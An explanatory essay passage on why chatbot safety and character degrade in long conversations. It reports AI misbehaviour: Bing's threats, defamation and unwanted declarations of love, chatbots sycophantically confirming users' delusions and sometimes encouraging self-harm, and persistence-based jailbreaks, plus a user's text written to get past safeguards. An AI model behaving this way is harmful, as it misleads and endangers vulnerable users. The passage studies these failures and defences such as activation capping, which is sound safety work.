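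The simulated user is plainly adversarial. It wants something forbidden and, when refused, keeps varying its messages in the hope that one will work. These failures therefore fall outside ordinary use, and the figures are not evidence of what would happen to someone who chatted for 51 turns about a divorce or a thesis. They are more relevant to a desperate person who asks for the same thing over and over. Salmani and Lewis used only persistence, with no coded text, role-play or other tricks, and a desperate person can be persistent without planning to defeat the safeguards.

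Much of the decline came early. On the medical request, the share of safe replies from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 90% to 46% within six replies, then to 28% over the next 45. That looks more like an effect of repeated asking than of length. Salmani and Lewis do not attribute the decline to length alone either, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all accumulate together. As the conversations went on, the classifier judged more of the simulated user's messages harmless, yet the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. The earlier text probably had some effect, although a message that looks harmless to a classifier can still continue a harmful request.

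### How earlier text could weaken safeguards

One proposed mechanism is that the model gives less weight to the earliest text as a conversation grows longer. For every token it writes, a language model assigns each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the next one. It does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and within each head the weights add up to one. At the first turn the system prompt may be most of the text and receive much of the weight, but after a hundred turns the same total is also spread over everything the user and the chatbot have written since.

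Li and colleagues measured attention to the system prompt in one attention head of a small Llama 2 model over 12 conversations. The prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have shrunk smoothly with every word, whoever wrote it. The drops suggest that the other speaker's text causes most of the decline.

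Li and colleagues also tried increasing the model's attention to the system prompt. Their method raises the prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and shrinks the other weights to fit, so a power of 0.5 turns a share of 4% into 20%. The larger Llama 2 model then followed its prompt better but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. This is decent evidence that attention affects how well a model follows its prompt. It is weaker evidence that fading attention caused the drift, because making a model attend more to an instruction would probably help whatever the cause. Li and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis and state that they observed only that fading attention and drift occur together.

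Fading attention to earlier text can explain why a chatbot stops following system-prompt rules or overlooks the user's early statements, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts at turn 3. It is a less natural explanation for the loss of trained behaviour that OpenAI described, because a trained refusal does not depend on a sentence at the top of the conversation.

Another possible cause is the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. Once it has partly answered a borderline question, it is more likely to answer a slightly bolder one. After a few rounds, it may grant a request it would have refused at the start, even if the user has not become more forceful.

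This could account for part of the fall that Salmani and Lewis found, because their rates include replies that came after an earlier unsafe one. If one unsafe reply made all the later ones unsafe, a constant 10% chance of a first slip at each turn would lower the share of safe replies to 53% by the sixth turn, not far from the 46% that GPT-OSS-20B reached on the medical request. It cannot explain all of the fall, because all three models gave only safe first replies to the weapons request, so the chance of a slip there must have risen after the first turn. Salmani and Lewis suggest precedent as one possible cause but did not test it. An experimenter could test it by replacing the early concessions in a conversation with refusals and checking whether the later replies improve.

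In OpenAI's example, however, ChatGPT begins by pointing to a hotline, so precedent alone would keep it doing so. Something else has to cause the first bad reply. A small constant chance h of a bad reply on each turn is enough, given enough turns, and precedent could then lead to many more.

In the remaining mechanism, the model fails to connect a harmless-looking request with an earlier warning sign. For example, a man might write at turn 10 that he doesn't want to be alive any more, then ask at turn 90 for help finding a new home for his dog. A cheerful list of animal shelters would be a good answer for almost anyone else, but here it is a failure because giving away a loved animal can be preparation for suicide. The model might give the same list at turn 1. Its behaviour hasn't changed, but h has gone up because the earlier conversation has changed what a safe answer is.

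Failures of this kind can occur early in a conversation. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used simulated crises modelled on documented cases of harm and divided each into stages of growing severity. Of the harmful replies, 54.8% came in the first two stages, when distress shows only indirectly. The researchers concluded that current safeguards take effect only once the severity is explicit, though they also reported severe degradation at the most extreme stages. The 54.8% is a share of all harmful replies, not a failure rate, so it partly reflects how many replies fell into each stage. It is still a good reason to look for failures early in a conversation as well as late.

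### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported progress on this problem. The company built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing the ones most likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on them. In a related test of long conversations in which users ask for self-harm instructions, it found that the new version of GPT-5 was safer and that its safety held up better as conversations grew longer. This implies that OpenAI had seen the safety of earlier models decline in its own tests.

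It is unclear from the post whether 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If it referred to replies, a user who made 20 such requests would have about a 64% chance of receiving at least one bad answer. OpenAI cautioned that it selects test cases likely to draw out bad replies, and that the error rates do not represent average use.

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced a further update, aimed mainly at helping ChatGPT connect a request with earlier warning signs. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise signs that build up during a conversation, and it introduced the safety summaries that carry those signs into later conversations. In tests with a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that spread the signs over several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model,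 were 39% and 52% respectively.

These are internal tests that OpenAI built from hard cases to emulate high-risk situations, and it published the gains without the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise in safe responses from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Taken literally, though, it means the original score was at most two-thirds, because the new score cannot exceed 100%. ChatGPT therefore failed at least a third of the time on the long self-harm cases before the update. That is hard to reconcile with the 95% score from the previous October unless the new cases were harder or OpenAI scored them differently.

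In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries presumably misstate what a user wrote, and ChatGPT may then rely on the mistake in a later conversation.

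## Chatbots that drift out of their intended character

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft had designed it as a helpful search assistant, but within days it was insulting some testers and telling others that it loved them. Microsoft attributed this behavior to long conversations.

### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

In one exchange that spread online, a user asked Bing where the new Avatar film was showing. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023), Bing insisted that it was February 2022 and the film was not out yet, and when the user mentioned a phone that showed 2023, it suggested that the phone had a virus. At the end of the exchange, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Bing invited the user to admit being wrong and apologise,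 then wrote, "I have been a good Bing."

*Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, a Washington Post report in The Day, notes that screenshots are easy to fake and that the Post could not verify the ones posted online. But journalists soon got similar replies themselves. NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler* reports that when Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press asked Bing about news reports of its mistakes, Bing denied the mistakes, threatened to expose him, compared him to Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. At one point it erased a toxic answer within seconds and offered a fun fact about a cereal mascot, presumably because an automatic check had caught the answer after Bing displayed it. In a radio interview that WFAE (2023) published, NPR's reporter said the insults began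 only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut down the chatbot.

The most famous conversation took place on 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with Bing for two hours. *'I want to be alive 😈'* (Pringle, 2023) describes the transcript. Roose asked whether Bing had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of themselves that people repress. Bing answered that it wanted to be free, to make its own rules and to be alive, and it listed destructive things it might do, such as hacking websites. Later it said that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. When Roose replied that he was happily married, Bing insisted that he was not, and it returned to the subject when he tried to change it.

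Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*, reports that Roose admitted he had been trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. The list of destructive acts is therefore doubtful evidence about ordinary use. But he had not asked for the declarations of love and tried to stop them, although his earlier questions were still in the context and may have contributed. The person who wanted cinema times and O'Brien, who was critical of Bing but was not trying to make it insult him, provide much better evidence about ordinary use.

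On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had turned rude after being compared with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If the complaint is genuine, Microsoft had a written description of the problem more than two months before the launch, though nobody responsible for the chatbot seems to have read it.

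### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft gave the first official explanation on the night of 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge*. The company had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. Microsoft suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes answered in the tone of the question. It added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it. It had also not fully envisioned that people would use the chatbot for "social entertainment", in sessions that sometimes lasted two hours.

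Neither cause explains the known cases well. Bing's replies to the Associated Press turned defensive after only a handful of questions about its mistakes. Mirroring could explain why O'Brien's pointed questions drew hostile replies, but it doesn't explain why Bing professed love for Roose, who had not done the same, or why it wrote that it had lost all trust while the person asking about Avatar was still offering to help. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone, since the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

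On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 turns per day, and had Bing clear the context after each session. It justified this by noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Testers wanted longer chats back, and four days later Microsoft raised the limit to six turns. In *The new Bing and Edge*, the company attributed the restriction to "a handful of cases" and wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. Neowin (2023) reported a limit of ten turns on 8 March. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported the next increase, to 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had said the problems occurred.

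The cap can't serve as a test of the company's theory, because Microsoft made other changes at the same time. Mollman reported that by late February, Bing declined to continue the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft's engineers were also working on the quality of the chatbot's answers. Any improvement could have come from these changes.

### The model behind Bing

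People trying to make sense of this behaviour did not know which model they were talking to. At the launch, Microsoft said only that it had combined a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, with its own technology under the name Prometheus. The Associated Press identified the model as GPT-3.5. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in an article republished by Communications of the ACM, guessed that it was slightly newer, or possibly GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft confirmed in mid-March that it had been an early version of GPT-4 all along.

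According to Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft the previous summer. Gupta's complaint in November could therefore be about either that model or one of the older ones Microsoft had been testing in India.

The more important unknown is what post-training the early model had received. ChatGPT, from the same developer, seldom insulted anyone at the time. Narayanan thought that Microsoft had removed the guardrails, but it is just as possible that this early version of GPT-4 never had them, or that adapting it to search weakened them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Bing lost a well-established character or never had one.

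### The assistant as a character

A chatbot can drift out of character only if it has a character to begin with. In the persona account of Marks and colleagues, that character is the helpful assistant that post-training selects. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues had argued earlier that role play is a useful way to understand the behaviour of language models. On this view, "I want to be alive" is a line that the model wrote for a character called Sydney, and it is about as good a guide to the model's wishes as a line in a play is to the playwright's.

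A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist took the idea further in a 2025 essay, "the void". Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarise its argument that post-training never defined the assistant coherently, so it remains an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from all its training texts.

This would explain why Sydney's wishes were so conventional. Post-training presumably included many more questions about recipes and spreadsheets than about the assistant's repressed desires. A model asked Roose's question will therefore draw on whatever its training texts contain about artificial minds with secrets, including a great deal of science fiction. Such characters usually want to be human and to escape their makers.

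The idea that the model is playing a character is weak as an explanation because it can fit almost any reply after the fact. If the chatbot is rude, for example, one can say the model was playing a rude character. To predict a bad reply, someone has to determine which character the model is playing before the reply appears.

Some of Bing's behaviour doesn't look like part of a character. In one conversation it repeated "I am. I am not." over and over, which is more likely a fault in text generation, since each repetition makes another more probable. The mistake about the year probably arose because the training texts stopped before 2023, and only the refusal to back down looks like a matter of character. Training can also leave habits that are not tied to any one persona, as when OpenAI's goblins spread beyond the personality that had been rewarded for them. The word "play" is also a little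 misleading, because it suggests an actor behind the role with intentions of its own, and the account works without one.

### Measuring the distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues tried to find a way to measure the character in three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These models process text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so researchers can test whether a model's activations lie in one region when it plays a pirate and in another when it behaves as an assistant.

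The researchers drew up 275 human and nonhuman roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged how fully each reply took on the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. They then averaged the activations separately for replies that fully took on the role and replies that did so only partly, so a role could yield two points. They also collected replies from each model with no role, or with a neutral prompt such as "You are a large language model".

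Next, the researchers used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the direction along which the roles differed most. This direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. The default assistant lay almost at the edge of the consultants' end. Because the researchers had found the direction without including the default assistant, this is good evidence that the difference between the assistant and the other roles matters a great deal inside these models.

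They defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as a difference of two averages:

v = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average of the points for fully played roles).

A reply's position is the projection of its activations, h, onto this axis, given by the dot product ⟨h, v⟩. A high value means the model is close to its default persona.

To test whether the direction influences the persona or merely accompanies it, the researchers pushed the models along the axis by adding a multiple of v to their activations while they were writing. They told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name. Without a push, it gave its real name and its developer. With a push away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. With a stronger push, it called itself C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code". Gemma and Llama also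 wrote mystical, theatrical prose when pushed hardest. The resemblance to Bing, which had claimed to be human and written dramatically about its own existence, is suggestive, but nobody outside the two companies could take such measurements on that model.

The axis also affects models that have had no post-training. The researchers took versions of Gemma and Llama that had only learned to predict text, pushed them towards the assistant end, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. This is the study's best support for the character view, because it indicates that post-training built the assistant largely from helpful human characters already in the pretrained models.

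The axis leaves out much of what a model is doing. In ordinary chats, all the directions that separate the roles together accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations. The rest presumably reflects the subject and wording of the replies. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single straight line can capture everything about the assistant.

### Which conversations move a model

To see when models leave their default persona, the researchers had a frontier model (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The simulated users asked for help with code or writing, talked through emotional problems as they might with a therapist, or discussed whether AI systems are conscious. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of each kind with each of the three models being tested, which had no system prompt.

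The models drifted only slightly in conversations about code and writing, staying within the assistant's normal range, but drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The larger drift occurred without any jailbreak attempts, whichever model played the user.

The researchers sorted user messages by how far the model's replies were from its assistant character. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or a tighter sentence kept the model close to that character. The replies furthest from it followed messages that pushed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience is like, asked for a particular literary voice or confided something painful. One of the confiding messages only described how badly the person's hands had shaken in a pottery class.

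These results fit several of the Bing conversations, in which the users had made the chatbot itself the topic. Roose asked about a hidden self, O'Brien asked the chatbot to account for its mistakes and asked whether it should exist, and Gupta's trouble started with a comparison to a robot.

The findings of Lu and colleagues fit Yuanbao badly. Its users wanted code corrected or a picture revised, and requests like these kept the three models in character. Yuanbao runs on a different model, so its behavior doesn't contradict the findings, but it does suggest that a chatbot can become abusive without the gradual movement they measured. It seems a better guess that Yuanbao's model happened to generate a rare bad output early in the conversation and then stayed consistent with it.

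To test whether drifting out of character leads to worse replies, the researchers gave Qwen and the other models one of the 275 roles and a harmless question, measured how far the answer was from the assistant character, and then asked something harmful, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. They used 2,750 different openings and 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant character, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation (r) between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model.

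Squaring those figures shows that position accounts for 15–27% of the differences between openings, so most of the variation comes from other factors, including the choice of role. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Models close to the assistant, by contrast, very rarely gave harmful answers. Leaving the default persona therefore seems to make harmful answers possible but not likely. These models were also following an assigned role, which is different from drifting during an hour-long conversation about someone's divorce.

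### Does drift build up?

How far a chatbot strays from its intended character may depend more on the latest user message than on gradual drift, in which each turn carries the model a little further out. Lu and colleagues used a small separate model to turn each of about 15,000 user messages into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then tried to predict the position of the next reply from these numbers. The messages accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

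Two simple models help to interpret this. Suppose first that the position p after message m depends on that message alone:

p(t) = f(m(t)).

Then the message predicts the position well. It predicts the change poorly, because consecutive messages in a conversation tend to be alike and most of what is left is noise. Now suppose that drift accumulates, so that each message adds a push to wherever the model already was:

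p(t) = p(t−1) + g(m(t)).

The message should then predict the change in the chatbot's character well, since the change is the push that the message gives. The results look much more like the first model, in which a user who writes about code at turn 40 would get the usual assistant back, however strange turn 39 was.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the regression pooled all four kinds of conversation, and a message about a bug in some code is easy to tell from one about grief. Some of the 53–77% may therefore reflect differences between topics, which would appear even if the model moved slowly within each one. Second, each message reflects some of the earlier conversation. A simulated user whom the model has encouraged for ten turns writes something wilder at the eleventh, and the model responds to that. In that case the change builds up gradually through their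 exchange, and a regression on single messages would miss it.

Individual conversations offer some evidence that drift has inertia. In one of the researchers' case studies, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information. It took several requests for practical explanations to bring it back to the assistant's range, and when the user then asked about a fake passport, it refused in only half of the reruns. Bing was even harder to bring back, since Roose's attempts to change the subject did not work. But in both conversations the user deliberately pushed the model out of character, so neither is enough to settle how a model behaves without such pressure.

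### Activation capping

If leaving the assistant's region makes harm possible, a developer could try to keep the model inside it. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At certain layers, for every token, they replace the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position they allow. If the position is already above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ.

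Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, 0.5) and τ = 2. The position of h along the axis is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, which is 1 below the limit τ. The formula therefore adds v once and gives (1.6, 1.3), whose position is 1.6 × 0.6 + 1.3 × 0.8 = 2. The part of h at right angles to the axis does not change, so in principle the reply can stay on the same subject and differ only in how far it is from the assistant character.

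The researchers set τ at about the assistant's typical position and found that capping worked best on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the method on 1,100 prompts, each combining a harmful question with a jailbreak that told the model to become someone likely to comply, such as an extremist. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

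That is an impressive result for such a simple change, but a good deal of harm remains. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time on the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26–35%. The same questions without any jailbreak drew harmful replies in 0.5–4.5% of cases. The researchers also chose the layers and the limit because they did well on these tests, so the 60% figure probably overstates the reduction somewhat.

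The bigger difficulty in applying the 60% figure to ordinary use is that it comes entirely from jailbreaks. The evidence on drift without a jailbreak consists of a few case studies in which a person or a frontier model played the user. In one, the user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, a user who had grown attached to Llama wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen gave more measured replies and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour, and Llama identified the signs of serious distress.

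Replaying the messages makes the comparison clean but artificial, because someone whom the chatbot had gently encouraged to ring a friend would probably have written something different next. A handful of conversations can show that capping sometimes helps, but not how often. The natural next step would be to run the hundreds of simulated therapy-like conversations with and without capping and count the harmful replies.

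Capping would also have to let users ask for a different character. A novelist's request for a bitter narrator, for example, is the kind that moves a model away from its assistant character. It is somewhat reassuring that Qwen still played the broker with capping, but offered legal alternatives or refused when the user asked for something unethical.

None of the three models was a frontier model when the study appeared in January 2026, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic, but they studied only open-weight models. The measurement requires access to a model's activations, so only the developers of the chatbots most people use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, could find out whether those chatbots have a similar axis and drift along it in the same conversations.

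### Attractor states

Researchers can study a commercial model's text without access to its activations, for example by letting the model talk to itself. With no human to introduce anything new, the model's tendencies can build up. An attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that such conversations settle into from many different starting points.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 tended towards what it called "spiritual bliss". Ko and Geiping report that this happened in more than 90% of the conversations. The copies moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and ended by exchanging symbols. One proposed cause is that each copy mirrors the other's positive tendencies slightly more strongly, so a small bias grows with every turn.

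Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in other models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one for and one against, and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations started out similar across models, but each model's conversations ended in a separate region of this numerical space. The same thing happened when the researchers asked both copies to discuss the topic without assigning them sides.

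Ko and Geiping's main score for how separate these regions are is not good evidence that the regions exist. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's replies around their own centre. Ko and Geiping treat any value above one as a sign of separation, and all eight models they list exceed one. However, the average squared distance between two groups of points always equals the spread of the first plus the spread of the second plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore can't fall below one, and two models with exactly the same replies would score two. Four of the eight models score less than two. The researchers also calculated other measures, and the plotted conversations do move apart, so the regions may well be real.

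The conversations between different models are more relevant to users. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. So a partner's style can change how a model behaves even if the partner isn't trying to change it, as Microsoft had suspected its testers' tone did. However, the participants were all models, and the habits that spread were harmless. The study covers newer commercial models than Lu and colleagues did, but it measured texts rather than activations, so it doesn't replicate their axis.

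Most people interrupt this kind of build-up without noticing, by introducing a new task, mentioning an outside fact or getting impatient. In ordinary use, the closest thing to a model talking to itself is probably a long conversation with someone who welcomes each reply and asks for more of the same.

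## Chatbots that confirm a user's false beliefs

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for routine office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) cites press reports that he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

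After long conversations with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The transcripts indicate that he and another man eventually suspected the chatbot of simply agreeing with them, but carried on anyway. Brooks later helped researchers find other people with similar experiences. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people, had recorded almost 300 cases by early 2026.

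The parents of Bowen Wan, the Seattle engineer who died after stopping her epilepsy medicine, allege that ChatGPT confirmed a much more ordinary false belief, that she could stop safely. If their account is accurate, ChatGPT explained each new symptom in a way that fit this belief, when the symptom should have weakened it.

### How agreement turns into a spiral

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user in ways that sacrifice truth or the user's interests. A chatbot is sycophantic if it calmly adopts a user's mistaken view of the world, even without praising them. This is probably more dangerous than flattery for a person who is losing touch with reality.

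A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot take turns strengthening a false belief. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that the number plates she sees on her morning walk seem to carry messages for her, though she isn't sure. The chatbot calls this a fascinating observation and suggests that she write the numbers down and look for a pattern.

The suggestion does more damage than the compliment, because she did not think of it herself and can take it for independent support. She comes back the next day with a list and more confidence. The context now contains her claims and the chatbot's agreement with them, which makes the model more likely to agree again. If the product stores memories, a new conversation may begin from the same point. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, who examined 17 reported cases with colleagues, described the effect to Scientific American as "a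 sort of echo chamber for one" (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*).

The press often calls the result "AI psychosis". Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, consider the term too strong, because most reported cases involve delusions, often grandiose, without the hallucinations or disordered thought typical of psychotic illness. Common themes of the delusions are a cosmic revelation, a conscious chatbot and a love affair with the chatbot.

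### Agreement in everyday advice

The best measurement of sycophancy outside such extreme cases comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts (such as forging a supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Another model then judged whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

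According to the abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. On the advice questions, people approved in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, more than twice as often. The Reddit posts were chosen so that the forum approved of none, and the models approved in 51% of cases, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. A Stanford news article (2026) describes the 49% as an average over these two sets.

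The models also approved of harmful acts in 47% of the replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model took a clear position in 1,432 of its 6,560 replies, so it openly approved of roughly one harmful act in ten. The other replies could still be harmful, because the researchers found that people often read a neutral answer as approval.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how approval affects people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set to either approve or disapprove.

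After the live chats, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. People also rated the approving replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither the tone of the reply, warm or neutral, nor the belief that a human had written it changed how people judged the dispute.

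Because the researchers assigned people to the two chatbots at random, the difference in replies must have caused the difference in confidence. But they included no neutral chatbot, so some of the one-point gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended straight after a single conversation, and a quarrel with a friend is very different from a belief that the universe is false. The study is good evidence that agreement makes ordinary people surer of themselves, which is one step of the loop.

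### A spiral in a perfectly rational user

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly to test whether only gullible or unwell people would repeat this loop many times.

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking each is 50% likely. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she expresses that worry 60% of the time.
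2. The chatbot looks at two fresh pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each points towards the truth with a probability of 60% and away from it with a probability of 40%.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
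4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

In the fourth step, a headline that points to danger changes her odds as follows:

new odds of danger = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4) = old odds × 1.5.

Suppose vaccines are safe, but the user starts with odds of 1 to 1 that they are dangerous. She mentions a doubt about the flu jab, and the chatbot tells her about a severe allergic reaction. Her odds of danger rise to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, which makes her more likely to voice the doubt again. A second such report takes her to 69% and a third to 77%. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, her odds are 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130 to 1, and she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

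With an impartial chatbot, the chance of ever getting that far is (0.4 / 0.6) to the power of 12, which is less than 1%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, about half of the simulated users become certain of the falsehood and the rest become certain of the truth, depending mostly on which opinion they happened to voice early on. The risk rises with π, the share of replies that are sycophantic, and is significantly higher even when that share is one in ten. A chatbot that makes up claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion, does less harm.

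The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from inventing anything. This helped, but the chatbot could still choose which of two true headlines to report. A randomly picked headline points to danger 40% of the time, but the chance that at least one of two does is 64% (1 − 0.6²). A user who mistakes a selected headline for a random one will therefore give it too much weight.

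The second remedy was to warn the user, who then tried to work out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot was. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user usually noticed and stopped trusting the chatbot. A warned user was worse off with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that made up facts, presumably because selection is harder to detect. This may partly explain why suspicion did not protect Torres or Brooks.

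The model proves that a spiral is possible even when the user's only error of reasoning is misplaced trust. It is less convincing as an account of how a healthy person comes to hold a bizarre belief, because its user starts out giving the belief a 50% chance. Someone who gave a wild idea odds of one in a million would need 34 more confirming reports than opposing ones just to become undecided, and would hardly ever voice the idea. The user also has no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult. The chatbot has no memory, so the model leaves out the half of the loop in which earlier agreement makes the chatbot more likely to agree.

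### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Chat logs can show what real delusional spirals look like, which simulations can't. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people, who either reported psychological harm in a survey or came through the Human Line Project. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 28 codes, such as "the chatbot implies that it is sentient", and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. In a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' majority view 78% of the time, so percentages based on its labels are rough.

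More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic according to one passage of the paper, and more than 80% according to another. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas; one compared a remark to intellectual property worth billions. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 logs it claimed feelings or consciousness.

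Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged users who wrote about hurting others, a third of cases and 17%. The lower figure may be an error, since 16.7% is also the share of cases in which they discouraged violence. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

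These percentages can't be compared with rates in ordinary conversations, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. One user whose logs were included had the chatbot write a text to restore its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations. The text was written to get past the safeguards, whatever the user believed about the chatbot's soul, so the conversations that depended on it don't count as ordinary use.

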